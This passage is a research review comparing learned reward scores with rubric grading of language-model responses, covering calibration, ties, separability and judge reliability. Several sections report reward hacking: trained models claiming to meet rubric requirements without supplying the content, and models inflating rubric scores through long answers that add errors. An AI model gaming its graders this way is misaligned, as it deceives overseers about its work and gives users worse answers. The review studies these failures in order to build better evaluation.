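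The examples support both readings equally, so the 30% is not an error rate. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-based choice is not always reasonable, and they describe their design as a worst case. Real preference data usually contain at least some choices that separate a value from a surface feature. The benchmark shows that these models consistently favoured surface features when the evidence was balanced. The values were also recognizable in the options. When the researchers told people which value a user held, people identified the matching option 91% of the time, although this is easier than inferring the value from examples.

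It is unclear how far this applies to learned scores, because the models made predictions from examples in a prompt rather than through a head fitted to the choices. The models, which include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, are also old as of late 2026. A head fitted on a newer model's internal features might lean towards a different explanation of the rankings. But when several explanations fit, any head will lean towards some over others, and a developer who has only the rankings cannot tell whether those match what people value.

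### Measured losses on unfamiliar responses

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists poor performance outside the training data among the known weaknesses of machine learning. It proposes collecting human feedback throughout training, so that the reward model keeps learning from the system's current outputs. A score fitted once to the original responses and never updated lacks this protection.

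LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of this problem in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took English summaries that people had already compared, machine-translated the texts into French, Spanish and German, and tested a small reward model on the translations. Translation mostly preserves meaning, so the original human choices should still apply, and any loss of accuracy comes mainly from the reward model's unfamiliarity with the new text.

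| What the researchers translated | Pairwise accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts only | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses only | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses hurt the learned score's performance much more than unfamiliar prompts did. This makes sense for a score fitted within prompts, because both responses in a pair share the same prompt, so any difference between their scores has to come from the responses.

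LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words in the responses, in varying amounts. Calibration was worst with moderate changes, because accuracy fell before the reward model's confidence did. With heavy changes, confidence fell too and calibration became excellent. But a perfectly calibrated score can still be useless, for example if it predicts 50% for every pair and is right half the time. The researchers doubted whether the human choices still applied to heavily scrambled text, and they tested only one reward model, which is now very dated. The moderate case is more relevant here, because a newer model's responses are unfamiliar but not nonsense.

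### Learning from another model's responses

In practice, unfamiliar responses usually come from a different model rather than from translation. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a score learned from one model's responses is applied to another's. They built two reward models to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a fairly weak model, to answer medical questions. One was trained on pairs of Qwen's own answers and the other on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. GPT-4.1 labelled the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained Qwen to maximise each learned score and had GPT-4.1 compare the results with answers from a stronger version of Qwen. They also measured performance on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-written rubrics.

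| Source of the score used in training | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Qwen's own answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model, Gemini's answers | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Reward model, both sets of answers | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined with one pair of Gemini's answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric refined with four varied pairs from strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

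The reward model trained on Gemini's answers was worse at scoring Qwen's answers than the one trained on Qwen's own, even though Gemini's answers were better. One plausible reason is that two answers from a strong model seldom differ in elementary mistakes, so the reward model had few chances to learn how much such mistakes matter, and Qwen makes them often. Adding Gemini's answers to Qwen's own in the training data raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned superficial features that lead a language-model judge to prefer an answer.

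They argue that rubrics avoid this problem by design. A criterion such as "states that urgent imaging is needed" applies to answers from any model, and the judge has no reason to consider tone or layout unless a criterion mentions them. The fairest test of this argument compares the two methods that used a single pair of Gemini's answers for each prompt. The rubric scored higher than the reward model on both win rate (26.5% to 22.4%) and HealthBench (0.316 to 0.280).

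The comparison is somewhat biased in the rubric's favour. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the final answers, and HealthBench is a form of rubric grading. The rubric method also had a capable language model write criteria for every prompt, while the reward model was much smaller. However, the rubric written from the prompt alone did worse than the reward model based on Qwen's own answers. Rubric grading also ignores whatever the criteria omit, which is a weakness when people care about it. Because GPT-4.1 supplied all the preferences, the experiment cannot show whether people would have agreed with the rubric or the learned score.

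Zhang and colleagues leave open the possibility that a learned score can work on responses from a new model. Their reward models had only about 5,000 pairs from each source, and they point to other projects that succeeded with responses from many models and as many as 20 million examples. Variety is probably as important as quantity. Responses from many models are more likely to include short answers with high rubric scores and long answers with low ones, and a reward model needs such examples to separate length from rubric score.

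Training on a score adds a further complication, because it changes the responses being scored. In the standard set-up that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to

(original probability) × exp(score / β)

where β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the original model. Suppose the original model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. Responses in the top tenth by score then rise from 10% of the model's output to about 63%. The score itself has caused a change of mix, in favour of whatever it rates highly. If it overrates some rare kind of response, that kind becomes common. In their calculations, a score that misorders the best responses can look acceptable early in training and then lead to a collapse in quality. A score that orders only the top tenth correctly can come close to the best possible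 result.

### A score that stayed calibrated

A learned score does not always fail when the responses change. Agnihotri and Kapoor provide the strongest counterexample. They tracked a score's calibration while the model being trained on it changed. Their score comes from a language model with an added head. Given a mathematics problem and a proposed answer, it outputs a probability that the final answer is correct. They adjusted these probabilities with two calibration parameters, fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then froze the whole scoring system.

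The researchers used the learned score to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps. The model improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on a standard mathematics test, and its answers on that test became about a quarter longer. Every training problem had an answer key that the score never used, so the researchers could check all 25,600 answers produced during training. The score's expected calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary next-word probabilities of the same underlying language model without the special head, calibrated in the same way. The score's average stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true rate of correct answers throughout, so the model in training had not learned to inflate it.

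Calibration had therefore carried over from four models' answers to the changing answers of a fifth. But the shift was modest, because a small model still writes step-by-step solutions to the same sort of problem after 100 steps of training. CoVal's paragraphs differ from GPT-5's structured guides in length, format and purpose.

A larger change in the mix of problems did make the score's predictions too high. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran the training again using only problems that the original model usually failed, where 83% of its answers were wrong. The score still separated right answers from wrong ones well, but its average prediction was 0.28 when the true rate of correct answers was 0.17. The calibration parameters had been fitted on problems of mixed difficulty and did not suit the harder set. The researchers suggest refitting them on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.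 A refit of that size on programming tasks reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

The main reason for caution is that this score predicts correctness, not preference. An answer to a math problem is right or wrong whichever model wrote it, so the rule that links answers to labels cannot change. Correctness is also absolute, so the score has a meaningful zero point across prompts, whereas rankings determine only the differences between responses to the same prompt. Neither advantage applies to the question about the school speed limit, where people may value brevity in a short answer and thoroughness in a long one.

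The same study provides direct evidence that doing well at one target does not guarantee doing well at the other. The benchmarks RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 consist of preferred and rejected responses. On these benchmarks, the conventional reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs gave more accurate probabilities than the new score after the researchers calibrated the two with the same number of labels.

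## Separating responses is different from ranking them correctly

A learned preference score usually spreads out a new model's responses more than rubric grading does. Several responses may share one rubric score but each have a different learned score. The wider spread doesn't guarantee that people prefer the higher-scored response, though it can make the learned score look more discerning. It depends largely on the score's units, how many values the score can take and which features of a response affect it.

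### Measures of separation

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, compute two measures from a group of responses to one prompt. The tie rate is the share of pairs whose scores differ by less than a small threshold. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their average. Suppose eight responses to the speed-limit question have rubric scores of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. Of the 28 possible pairs, 10 are tied at 1 and one is tied at 0.75, so the tie rate is 11/28, or 39%. The standard deviation is 0.18.

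To compare two models, a developer can average each model's scores over the same prompts and divide the gap between the averages by its standard error, the noise from testing only a sample of prompts. Suppose the newer model leads by 0.05 over 100 prompts, and the lead varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error is 0.25/√100 = 0.025, so the gap is twice its standard error, which most researchers would call a clear difference. With 2,500 prompts, the same gap would be ten times its standard error. A large enough test makes any consistent difference look clear, whatever causes it. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) suggests a similar effect in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The site separated every pair of models in the paper's comparison, perhaps partly because it had more votes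 than the other benchmarks had judgments.

A developer can calculate all these figures without any human judgments. Pairwise accuracy and calibration require people's choices.

### What happens when scores are ten times larger

Suppose a developer multiplies every learned score by ten.

| Measure | Original score | Score × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation within a prompt | 0.4 | 4 |
| Gap between two models' averages | 0.05 | 0.5 |
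| That gap divided by its standard error | 2 | 2 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Predicted preference in a pair originally 0.2 apart | 55% | 88% |

Every gap widens but no order changes, so pairwise accuracy stays the same. Calibration changes because wider gaps predict stronger preferences. If the original score was calibrated, people choose the higher-scored response in 55% of such pairs, and the new score overstates their preference by 33 percentage points.

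Ranks avoid the problem of units. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) replace each response's raw score with the share of a reference model's responses to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. They call this share a "calibrated reward", but they don't mean calibration in the sense of matching predicted preference rates to observed ones. They prove that the share stays the same under any strictly increasing rescaling of the raw scores, such as multiplying them by ten. When they plotted raw scores against ranks for 100 responses to each of ten prompts, the relation varied by prompt, so the same gap in raw scores can mean a large difference in rank on one prompt and a small one on another.

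Balashankar and colleagues also prove that, if no two responses tie, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original score. Ranks from a good reward model, a word count or random numbers would all have the same spread. Once scores are converted to ranks, only ties can make one score separate the responses to a prompt more than another does.

### Why rubric scores tie

A rubric with four equally weighted criteria has only five possible scores, so any eight responses must include ties. Ties become more common as models improve. The table below assumes that every response has the same chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others.

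| Chance of meeting each criterion | Responses that meet all four | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 27% |
| 90% | 66% | 52% |
| 98% | 92% | 86% |

Unequal weights allow more distinct scores, but they can't separate two responses that both meet every criterion. They can also create new ties. With the weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 used earlier, a response that meets only the essential criterion ties with one that meets only the other two. A preference head that uses criterion verdicts also gives the same score to any two responses with the same verdicts.

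A head that uses internal features almost never produces an exact tie, because two differently worded responses rarely have identical features. Its scores can also differ more when new responses fall outside the range of the original ones. Suppose a head adds 0.5 for every hundred words and the original responses ranged from 100 to 400 words. Length could add at most 1.5 to the difference between two of their scores, which alone gives a predicted preference of 82% for the longer response. For two new responses of 400 and 2,000 words, length adds 8, which alone gives a predicted preference of over 99.9%. As the example of P and Q showed, the rankings may not have determined the weight on length.

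Rubric scores often reach a ceiling during training. Chen and colleagues used rubric scores to train Qwen3-8B on groups of eight responses to the same prompt. In 24.5% of the 32,653 groups they examined, all eight responses had exactly the same score. That score was near the top of the scale, at 0.8 or higher, in 95.5% of the tied groups. The average standard deviation of scores within a group also fell during training, from 0.073 to 0.064.

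*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher rate for a model trained on science questions. Late in one run, all eight responses received full credit in 41.2% of groups. Many of these responses did not deserve it, because the model had learned to state that its answer met the requirements without supplying the content, and the judge often accepted the statement. When the researchers had the judge regrade suspicious responses and quote evidence for each content criterion, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A group can therefore tie at full marks because the responses are all good or because the judge missed their faults.

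A rubric can separate responses that another score rates equally. *ARBOR* (2026), a study of models that search for information, started with a reward based only on the final answer. In some groups, every attempt received the same reward. Adding a rubric for the search process separated the attempts in 32–42% of those groups. The rubric helped most when every attempt had failed, because some failed searches were more promising than others.

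### When a tie loses information

Two responses may tie because the rubric leaves out something people care about, or because they are about equally good. Chen and colleagues try to tell these cases apart by measuring how varied the responses are. They count distinct three-word sequences and compare numerical representations of the responses' meaning. When a group has little spread in its scores, they leave it out of training if the responses are nearly identical. If the responses are varied, they treat the rubric as the problem and use the group to train a better rubric generator. This is a sensible first check, but varied responses can still be equally good, as when two people give equally good advice about a speed limit in different words.

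Sometimes the verdicts on individual criteria contain information that the total score discards. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats criteria like exam questions of varying difficulty and estimates the overall quality that best explains which ones a response met. Two responses that each meet three criteria can then receive different scores because they met different ones.

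The amount of extra separation depended heavily on which S-shaped curve the method used to link a response's quality to its chance of meeting a criterion. Yazdani and colleagues compared two standard curves of similar shape. Among pairs that met equal numbers of criteria, the method separated 83.3% in a medical dataset and 39.3% in a science dataset with one curve, but none with the other. The verdicts and difficulty estimates were the same, so the choice of curve accounted for the whole difference. The new order might be better than a tie, but the separation alone isn't evidence of that.

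Another approach is to write finer criteria. *RuACT* (2026) takes a criterion that every response meets and has a language model propose more specific versions. "Cites evidence" might become "gives the size of the effect" or "names the source of each figure". *RuACT* keeps up to three versions that some responses in the group meet and others fail, and splits the original criterion's weight among the original and the versions it keeps. This rule guarantees some separation on the chosen criteria, but it doesn't test whether people care about the difference. Someone who wants a quick answer about speed limits may be just as happy without the size of the effect.

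*GenRubric* (2026) goes further and trains a rubric-writing model to increase spread. Part of the reward is the standard deviation of the scores that a rubric gives to a set of responses. Other parts encourage wide coverage and discourage duplicate criteria. The spread reward alone would favour a criterion about an irrelevant habit if half the responses had that habit.

Chen and colleagues also reward a new rubric for separating responses. They take a pair from a group with little spread in scores and reward the rubric for widening the gap in favour of whichever response the old rubric scored higher. If the old order was wrong, this reinforces the mistake. When the old scores were equal, a fixed rule picks the response to favour, so the direction is arbitrary. This was uncommon, since only about 5% of the pairs in their diagnostics were near-ties. The researchers also checked the rubrics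 against labelled preferences on RewardBench 2, which is better evidence of a correct order than wider gaps are. The average score was 49.2, compared with 46.0 for rubrics from an earlier method.

### How ties change pairwise accuracy

How ties are counted can change which score appears more accurate. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of new responses and express a preference in every pair. The rubric gives both responses the same score in 40 pairs, while the learned score has no ties.

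| | Right | Wrong | Tied | Ties dropped | Ties count half | Ties count as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | 45 | 15 | 40 | 75% | 65% | 45% |
| Learned score | 66 | 34 | 0 | 66% | 66% | 66% |

The rubric score is well ahead if the developer drops its ties, almost level if each tie counts as half, and far behind if ties count as errors. The CoVal researchers dropped tied rubric scores, Balashankar and colleagues count a tie as half a win, and *RewardUQ* counts ties as errors. Dropping ties hides how often a score fails to separate two responses. Counting them as errors treats each tie as if the score had ranked the wrong response higher. Counting them as half gives the expected accuracy of breaking each tie with a coin toss.

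Reporting the tied pairs separately is more informative. Suppose that in the 60 pairs the rubric separates, the rubric is right in 45 (75%) and the learned score in 42 (70%). In the 40 pairs the rubric ties, suppose the learned score is right in 24 (60%). A developer could use the rubric first and the learned score only to break ties, which would get 69 of the 100 pairs right. But 40 pairs are too few to be confident that the learned score breaks ties better than chance, since random guessing would get at least 24 right about 13% of the time. If the learned score had been right in only 20 of the tied pairs, using it to break ties would have been no more accurate than guessing.

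People also judge some responses to be equal. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) leaves out comparisons that people voted a tie. This is common and makes accuracy simple to calculate, but it gives a score no credit for correctly tying two responses. If people have no preference between two responses, a rubric tie describes this better than a large gap in the learned score. An even split in votes is harder to interpret, because it can also mean that people have strong but opposite preferences.

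### Separating models by their style

A score can clearly separate two models by detecting only how they write. Suppose one model's responses average 300 words and another's average 500, and the difference in length varies across 100 prompts with a standard deviation of 200 words. The average difference is then ten times its standard error, so word count clearly separates the models. But if people choose each model's response half the time, regardless of length, word count has a pairwise accuracy of only 50%. A score that detects a house style, such as frequent headings or a standard closing offer of help, could produce the same result.

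Frick and colleagues tested a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which scores responses by length, on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from five benchmarks. It chose the correct answer 46% of the time on average and 31% of the time on programming problems, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, found a related effect in language-model judges. They built Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to give more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. When the researchers adjusted statistically for length and formatting, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary version 41.7. Most or all of the gap between the two versions was therefore associated with length and formatting.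 This does not prove that the extra detail was worthless, since people may want some of it.

### Separability and human agreement as distinct measures

Because of such problems, Li and colleagues reported separability and agreement with humans as distinct measures. They repeatedly resampled the judge's comparisons to calculate a 95% confidence interval for each model's score. Separability is the share of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap. For agreement, a pair counts as 1 if the benchmark and human votes on Chatbot Arena both clearly separate the models in the same order, −1 if in opposite orders, and 0 if either result is unclear. A third measure, the Brier score, penalises confident but wrong predictions.

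| Prompts and judge | Separability | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| 250 selected prompts from WildChat, GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| 250 random prompts from WildChat, GPT-4 Turbo | 75.6% | 36.4% |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | 87.4% | 90.9% |
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.1% | 84.8% |
| Arena-Hard, Claude 3 Opus | 83.7% | 66.7% |

Random prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, separated three quarters of the model pairs, but agreement with people was low. On Arena-Hard, Claude 3 Opus separated three more of the 190 model pairs than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its agreement with people was 18 percentage points lower. Some agreement figures are higher than the corresponding share of pairs separated, which would be impossible if the average covered every pair. The published agreement figures therefore appear to leave some pairs out, so subtracting one measure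 from the other would be misleading.

Frick and colleagues applied the same measures to both learned scores and judges, using 16,038 human comparisons of responses from 20 models. Athene-RM-8B, a learned score, had a separability of 83.7% and a pairwise accuracy of 64.6%. GPT-4o, acting as a judge with one standard set of instructions, had a lower separability of 76.3% but a higher accuracy of 67.1%. A combination of several judges did well on both measures, with the highest accuracy, 68.6%, and one of the highest separability figures, 84.2%.

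To test which measure was more useful, they then trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B with nine different reward models and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. Pairwise accuracy best predicted how well people liked the trained models. Separability also predicted this to some extent, but less well.

More recent results from Chen and colleagues show that a learned score can order a fixed set of responses well and still be a poor guide for training a model, whose responses keep changing. Skywork-RM-V2, a learned score, reached 86.4 on RewardBench 2, far above any rubric method they tested. But the model they trained with it averaged only 63.5 on eight tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge, the lowest of any method, while the model trained with their own rubric method averaged 73.0. These tests mostly have right answers, so they don't show which trained model people would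 prefer.

### Consistent judges can be wrong

A developer might trust a rubric score because several judges give the same result. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) reports very close agreement between judges. Six configurations of two language models answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, then graded all the answers. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges explained only 0.2%. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if the judges were completely interchangeable, was 0.922.

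Agreement of this kind shows that changing the judge would make little difference to the scores, but not that the scores are right. Two programs that count words will always agree, whatever people think of the responses. Lin, who notes that "judges can agree and all be wrong", checked for obvious failures with a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers. The blank sheet received zero every time, and the official answers averaged 0.990. These results rule out gross errors on those exam questions, but ranking two competent answers is much harder. No human marker graded the answers, so the study cannot show whether people would have ranked them in the same order.

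The intraclass correlation depends on how well the scores separate the answers. It was only 0.466 for six questions whose sources gave no scoring rules beyond, at most, a reference answer. The correlation was low because the judges gave nearly every answer the same mark, which left little variation between answers. Their scores for the same answer differed by about as much as they did on questions with detailed rubrics.

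Essays showed the same pattern. The six configurations' essays scored within 0.04 of one another, whether or not the judges had a detailed rubric. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell good prose from better prose. Lin points out that only human raters could determine which.

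## How rubric grading can go wrong on new responses

Rubric scores, like learned scores, can become less accurate when the responses change, so a disagreement between the two doesn't show that the learned score is wrong. Anyone can read the criteria, and they apply to answers from any model. But the judge may misgrade a criterion, the criteria may omit something people care about, or the rubric may not settle how to weigh one quality against another.

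| Fault | Example with responses E and F | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Misgraded criterion | The judge passes E on "cites evidence", although its studies concern motorways | A more careful judge |
| Omitted criterion | E exaggerates how many accidents the new limit would prevent, and no criterion covers accuracy | A new criterion |
| Unsettled trade-off | E has the evidence, F is fair to the drivers, and nobody has decided which matters more | Weights or a rule that people accept |

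### A judge that gives too much credit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how misgrading changes as a model learns to earn a higher rubric score. "Reward hacking" means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions with automatically generated rubrics. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. At regular intervals, a panel of three much stronger models regraded the same responses against the same criteria.

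On the untrained model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, all three panel members rejected a growing share of the criteria it had just begun to credit. Measured by weight, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off.

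The GPT-4o-mini judge stayed the same, but training shifted the responses towards whatever it credited, so it was less accurate on later responses than on the untrained model's. GPT-OSS-120B, which had agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, stayed more accurate. The panel rejected between 15% and 28% of its new credits, with no upward trend.

Language models sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response left unstated, and in 29% it accepted something related but less precise than the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in almost the same proportions. Splitting a compound criterion, such as "names a study and gives the size of its effect", into two would help prevent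 the most common mistake, whichever model is the judge.

Human experts in this study gave pass-or-fail verdicts on about 6,400 response-criterion pairs, and the panel's models matched these verdicts about as well as human graders match one another on similar benchmarks. But the experts graded responses from older GPT-4 models. Nobody checked the panel's grades on the trained model's responses, where the panel's models could all make the same mistakes.

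### What the criteria leave out

A stronger judge can expose misgrading, but it can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses from the medical model trained under GPT-OSS-120B with the untrained model's responses on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared the responses without it.

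| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The content of the rubrics is a plausible explanation for the decline. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a type of formatting, and less than 9% was on criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted material. During training, the weighted share of "include" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. As responses met more "include" criteria, they also made more claims and more false claims, although the proportion of false claims did not rise with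 the score. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether rebalancing the rubric would prevent the decline.

This imbalance is hard to avoid when someone writes a rubric in advance, because they can list the facts a good answer needs but not every way an answer might mislead or waste the reader's time. CoVal's participants had read only short responses, so they had no reason to ask for brevity.

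Models supplied all the preferences in this comparison. Even without a rubric, they had instructions to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list containing several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. A patient who wants a thorough answer might choose differently. The result shows that the rubric conflicts with another reasonable standard, but not that doctors or patients would prefer the untrained model.

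The conflict was also weaker with HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on "avoid" criteria. Where both methods had a clear winner, the winners differed on 42% of prompts, compared with 72% for the automatically generated rubrics. The prompts differed too, so the balance of the rubric may not be the only reason.

### Points that make up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal but attributes it mainly to how the criteria are added up. In a weighted sum, a response can make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting several minor ones. Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and the rubric has four equally weighted criteria: advising urgent care, giving the reason for it, reminding the parent about fluids, and explaining how to take a temperature. A response that does everything except advise urgent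 care scores 0.75, while one that only advises urgent care and gives the reason scores 0.5.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on weighted sums of medical criteria, then measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both appropriateness criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in a long answer.

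Physicians wrote the criteria for both measures, but a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did all the grading. On a separate set of responses that physicians had graded, its agreement with them was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst on criteria in the "complex responses" category, where its agreement was 0.45 and the physicians' was 0.57. The exact size of the fall in appropriateness is therefore uncertain, though a second judge, from the same model family as the one used in training, also found that coverage rose and appropriateness fell, with a smaller fall.

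A simple test showed the problem before any training. The researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical questions and measured how much each edit changed the rubric score on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend an unwarranted, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |

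Deleting the most important advice mattered no more than rewording the answer. A developer could run this kind of test on any rubric.

To find the cause, the researchers kept the same criteria but combined them differently. One version grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. In the fever example, if urgent care and its reason formed one group and the two practical tips formed the other, both responses would score 0.5. The researchers' own method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description and names a fault that cancels the group's credit. Separately, they tried adding one general criterion, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking.

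| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum response length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating based on the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum plus the general criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
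| ProRubric plus the general criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria recovered 8.9 points of appropriateness, so the weighted sum was part of the problem. But adding a general criterion while keeping the weighted sum recovered 8.2 points, which suggests that the missing criteria mattered about as much. The researchers give this result less weight because the general criterion covers nearly the same things as the appropriateness measure. Their caution is fair, but the overlap also confirms that the original rubrics had left those things out. Even with both changes, the trained model stayed 11 points below the untrained one.

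The study also shows why another model's overall preference can't settle such a dispute. When two models compared medical answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna did in 94%. For science answers, the figures were 1% and 90%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave more credit for completeness, and GPT-5.6-luna penalized length more.

In both studies, the model trained directly on rubric scores, so it could easily learn the rubrics' weaknesses. A rubric is probably less misleading for a model that never trained on it or on similar ones. But developers now use rubric rewards widely, and long answers that cover many points could earn extra credit under many rubrics.

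### Rubrics that do not determine a winner

Even with complete criteria and perfect verdicts, a rubric may not determine which response wins. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. Response A suggests walking or taking the bus and compares the two, while Response B briefly recommends one option.

| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
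|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Under the first weighting A wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and under the second B wins by the same margin. If the rubric's author would accept either weighting, the rubric doesn't determine a winner. Pan and colleagues express this as a condition on the score gap:

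gap = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₖ(aₖ − bₖ)

Here a and b are the verdicts on the two responses for each criterion, and the weights add up to 1. A rubric supports a winner only if the gap between the weighted scores has the same sign under every acceptable weighting. In the travel example, the gap ranges from −0.40 to +0.40, so the rubric doesn't support a winner.

The same applies to E and F, whose order depends only on the weights. If the weights for evidence and for fairness to the drivers were swapped, F would lead by 0.65 to 0.50. If nobody had a good reason for the original weights, a learned score that favours F doesn't contradict anything the rubric's author decided.

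Language-model judges often choose a winner even when each response is better on a different criterion. Pan and colleagues tested this with TradeoffBench, a set of simple tasks whose criteria a program can check. They gave six models the correct verdicts on each pair and told them to choose a winner only if it was better on some criterion and worse on none. Without extended reasoning, the models handled every clear case correctly but chose a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. Some of these choices depended on which response came first. All 577 choices that stayed the same when the order changed went to the response that won on more criteria, although the models had been told not to use majority voting.

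Reasoning largely solved this problem when the rule was explicit. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. Reasoning helped less when the instructions didn't say how to weigh the criteria against each other. Under those instructions, GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger model, chose a winner in 44% of 400 judgments on pairs where the criteria conflicted. In 30% of the 400, it chose a winner without stating what it had assumed about the criteria's relative importance. A developer who sees only the verdict can't tell that the model has added its own value judgment.

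### Whose verdicts the rubric uses

Pan and colleagues then replaced the model judge with human ratings. In the MultiPref dataset, four people compared each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and made an overall choice. The researchers applied the same strict rule, that a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and compared the result with each person's overall choice.

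Across 2,707 choices, the rule contradicted a person's overall choice in 16 cases (0.6%) when it used that person's own criterion ratings. When it used the average ratings of the other three people, it contradicted 780 of the same choices (28.8%). Using a single other person's ratings caused a similar increase, so averaging does not explain the difference.

The only change was whose ratings went into the rule. Rubric grading always makes this change, because it uses a judge's verdicts in place of those of the person whose preference it is supposed to reflect. Two people can agree that helpfulness matters and still disagree about which response is more helpful.

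However, the contrast probably exaggerates the problem. Someone who already prefers a response may rate it higher on every criterion (the halo effect), which would make their own ratings match their overall choice unusually well. Some of the 28.8% is also ordinary disagreement about which response is better. Failing to match every individual matters less if a developer wants to predict what most people prefer.

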